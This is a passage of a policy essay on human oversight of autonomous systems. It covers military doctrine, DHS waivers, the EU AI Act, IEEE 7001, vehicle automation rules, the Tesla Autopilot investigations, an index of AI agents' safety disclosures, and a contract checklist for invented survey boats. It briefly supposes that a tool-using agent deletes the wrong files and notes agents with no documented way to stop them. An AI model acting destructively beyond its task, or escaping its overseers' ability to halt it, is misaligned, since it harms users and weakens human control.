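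The new targeting doctrine makes this clause more important because people who only monitor a system depend more on its display. NDTV reports that the doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

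Civilian agencies have waivers as well. The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, requires human oversight for high-impact uses, but it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy.

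In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that the policy's waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. He objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". That goes a little too far as a general principle, since an agency may need an exception in an emergency. But each of the three safeguards he names would take little effort, and a waiver without any of them can easily become permanent.

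### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as public bodies. Articles 13 and 14 cover "high-risk" systems, which the Act classifies by their purpose rather than their degree of autonomy. A program that only ranks job applicants for a manager is high-risk, even though it has little autonomy. Many safety functions in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, are also high-risk. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own laws. The invented survey boats would probably fall outside the high-risk class.

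Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The provider, which develops it, must also supply instructions that describe its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The deployer has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Requiring authority is valuable because the crews who shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot missiles had been discouraged from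 questioning the machine.

The article comes much closer to the four requirements than most laws do, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The provider must enable people to notice anomalies "as appropriate and proportionate", with no specification of how many people must notice them or how soon. The EU expects technical standards to supply these details. The clause on automation bias is the hardest to check. A provider could formally comply by putting a warning in the manual, but the student experiments give little reason to expect that a warning would make people catch more errors.

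For most of the listed uses, such as recruitment, providers assess their own systems. AI in regulated products usually goes through the product's existing approval process, which may involve an outside body. National authorities can demand documents, order a system off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine for a large company that breaches the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

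None of these high-risk duties applies in December 2026, because the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although special rules apply to public authorities. A buyer who wants understandable software before these dates has to require it in the contract.

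### A standard that grades transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, defines levels of transparency rather than autonomy. It sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A machine can therefore score well for investigators, who have its logs, but badly for its operator.

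The levels for users run from 0 (no transparency) to 5. In outline, a manual is enough for level 1, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

The company could use this scale to distinguish boat 1 from boat 3, although they have the same level of autonomy. It could require "at least level 3 for users" and reject boat 3, which offers only a manual and a log.

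A higher level is not always better, because a continuous explanation may distract an operator watching four boats. The level also describes only what the system offers, so the company would still have to test its operators.

### Levels with and without duties attached

SAE J3016 classifies driving automation by how the work is divided between the driver and the system, but it sets no requirements for displays. A carmaker assigns a system's level according to how it intends the system to work, and neither the car's screen nor the driver's performance changes that level. Regulators can attach duties to a similar division of work, as the United Nations vehicle regulations do.

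| Rule | Who watches the road | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, Level 2 | Driver | Nothing on displays |
| UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance | Driver | Status display, checks on the driver's engagement, and warnings that grow more urgent |
| SAE J3016, Level 3 | System | A request to take over, with no rules on its form |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | System | Status and failure display, checks that the driver is available, and rules for the takeover request |

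Under Regulation 157, a takeover request must include a visible signal together with a sound or vibration. The car must also stop any film or game playing on its own screen. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to bring itself to a stop. At the regulation's top speed of 130 kilometres an hour, it travels about 360 metres in that time.

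Ten seconds is usually enough time for a driver to take the wheel but not to steer steadily again. The regulation therefore protects better against a driver who doesn't respond than against one who takes over promptly but steers badly.

A carmaker needs approval from a national authority before selling such a system in countries that apply the regulation. In the United States, which has not joined this scheme, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

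The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has taken a similar approach to AI in aviation. In its guidance, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act largely by themselves. The guidance lists objectives for each level it covers, including giving users explanations they can understand and supporting their situation awareness. More objectives apply as the machine takes on more of the work. In late 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications based on this guidance. Until it adopts them, the objectives mainly indicate what evidence the agency is likely to want from an applicant.

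Levels are therefore useful to regulators as a trigger, provided that someone writes down what each level requires. The important part of Regulation 157 is its wording on the takeover request, which nobody could have derived from the label "Level 3". This supports the objection of Bradshaw and colleagues to using levels as a substitute for requirements, but not a broader claim that levels can't help people at all.

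Using levels to trigger duties also has drawbacks. If duties increase with the level, a manufacturer has a reason to claim a lower one. The driver's need for information also doesn't increase in step with the level. The display of what the car has detected matters more at Level 2 than at Level 3, because the Level 2 driver is still watching for mistakes, but a regulator who set duties by level would require less at Level 2.

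### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla classed Autopilot as Level 2, so the driver had to watch the road at all times. For years, the car checked this mainly by sensing whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for road vehicles, opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles.

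The agency reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Of 109 crashes with enough data, 59 involved a hazard that had been visible for at least five seconds, twice the reaction time assumed for the Tempe crash.

NHTSA concluded that the check on drivers' attention was too weak for such a permissive system, and that Tesla was an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems. It also found a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In the terms used for the boats, drivers didn't understand the limits of the system's competence, and the car did too little to detect when they stopped supervising it.

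These findings show that many drivers had time to act and didn't. They don't show whether cars with Autopilot crashed more or less often than others, because 956 is a count of crashes, not a rate per mile driven. The strongest part of the case is the comparison with other manufacturers, since all of them sold systems of the same level and Tesla stood out for combining a weak check with few restrictions.

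In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. It did not agree with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's analysis, but it acknowledged in its recall notice that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. Tesla issued a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on the steering function, and suspended use of that function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

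NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update was enough. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency had concerns after its preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could reverse that part. The second investigation was still open in late 2025.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been reaching for his phone, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In February 2026, the department said Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing.

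The Level 2 classification made clear that the driver was responsible, but it gave NHTSA no standard for how a car should keep the driver attentive. The agency therefore had to show that the design was a safety defect, which took more than two years and hundreds of crash reports. A rule like Regulation 171 would have let an authority examine the warnings before the cars went on sale. The authority might still have misjudged them, as the approval of the 737 MAX shows.

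### What developers of AI agents disclose

For most software agents, nobody checks the display before sale. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, shows that buyers can learn little from public documents. It covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 items of information on each.

| Information | Agents |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 |
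| No information about tests by outsiders | 23 of 30 |
| Some safety tests of the agent itself, among those with the most autonomy | 4 of 13 |

The last row rightly excludes tests of the underlying language model alone, because a model that answers questions safely may still delete the wrong files once it has tools. The index classifies agents by Feng's levels and places those that operate a web browser at L4 or L5, where the user is least involved. It also found autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them.

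The index records only what developers publish. An agent without a documented stop button may still have one, and large customers may get test results under a confidentiality agreement. The missing information still matters to operators, who can't use a stop button they don't know about, and to small buyers, who may have only the public documents.

Some buyers already demand more. The Pentagon's rules for AI tools that help write software, in force since September 2026, cover services used for its proprietary code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that suppliers must let designated authorities audit and monitor the use of these services. Development teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets used to write or test the software. A much smaller buyer could copy both clauses, although they were not written for people who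 supervise survey boats.

### A buyer's checklist

The survey company has no regulator to rely on, so its contract has to specify what the boats must do, what evidence the supplier must provide and when the company may refuse delivery. The boats and the numbers in this checklist are invented.

| Clause | Evidence to demand | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier lists the conditions in which the boats work and what they cannot detect | Trial recordings, including low sun and floating nets | The company finds a serious limit that is not on the list |
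| The screen shows each manoeuvre, its cause and the expected return within 2 seconds | Timed recordings, and a table of every mode and command | A late message, or two modes that look alike but answer a command differently |
| At least 90 per cent of trained operators explain a turn within 10 seconds while supervising four boats | First responses of 29 operators who are new to the test, with the reasons for any exclusions | One failure among the 29, or the supplier's own engineers among the participants |
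| The displayed cause is the real one | 100 replays with the cause removed | The boat still turns in more than 5 |
| A boat stops within 45 seconds of the command and slows down when it asks for a takeover | Timed trials on the water, over the normal radio link | Any stop that takes longer |
| A complete survey takes fewer than 100 person-hours | Time sheets from a trial survey, including repairs and gaps | A higher total with the agreed staffing |
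| The company can read and export every log | Logs from one trial day, which its own staff use to explain three turns | Nobody can work out why a boat turned |
| The supplier changes no software without notice and approval | Version number, list of changes and results of new tests | The delivered version is not the one tested |

The clause about software changes follows the White House memorandum, which calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A small company needs this protection at least as much as a government does, because an overnight update could rename a mode that its operators learned in training. The clause should allow an exception for urgent security repairs, as long as the supplier reports them the same day.

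If a clause can be waived, the contract should name the person who may waive it, require written reasons and set an end date for the waiver. Operators should also get a copy of the waiver, because letting an autonomous boat sail with a faulty rudder sensor is dangerous if the person watching the boat doesn't know about the fault.

The company can reject the boats only before accepting them, so it needs a warranty to cover faults that appear later. Suppose the supplier promises an average of no more than 3 late interventions per 1,000 turns, or 12 per 4,000. If the company could claim compensation whenever there were more than 12 in 4,000 turns, a supplier whose boats averaged exactly 3 per 1,000 would still have to pay about 42 per cent of the time by chance.

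A limit reached at 20 late interventions is fairer. If late interventions occur independently, a supplier at the promised rate would reach 20 about 2 per cent of the time, and one at double that rate about 82 per cent. The contract also has to set out what happens when the limit is reached. For example, it could require the supplier to repair the display and pay for both the repair and the retest, and allow the company to keep the boats in harbour.

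Late interventions also depend on the operators, so the supplier will reasonably want the warranty to lapse for any shift in which the company gives one person a fifth boat or uses untrained relief staff. The company should accept this, since its own test results wouldn't cover such a shift either.
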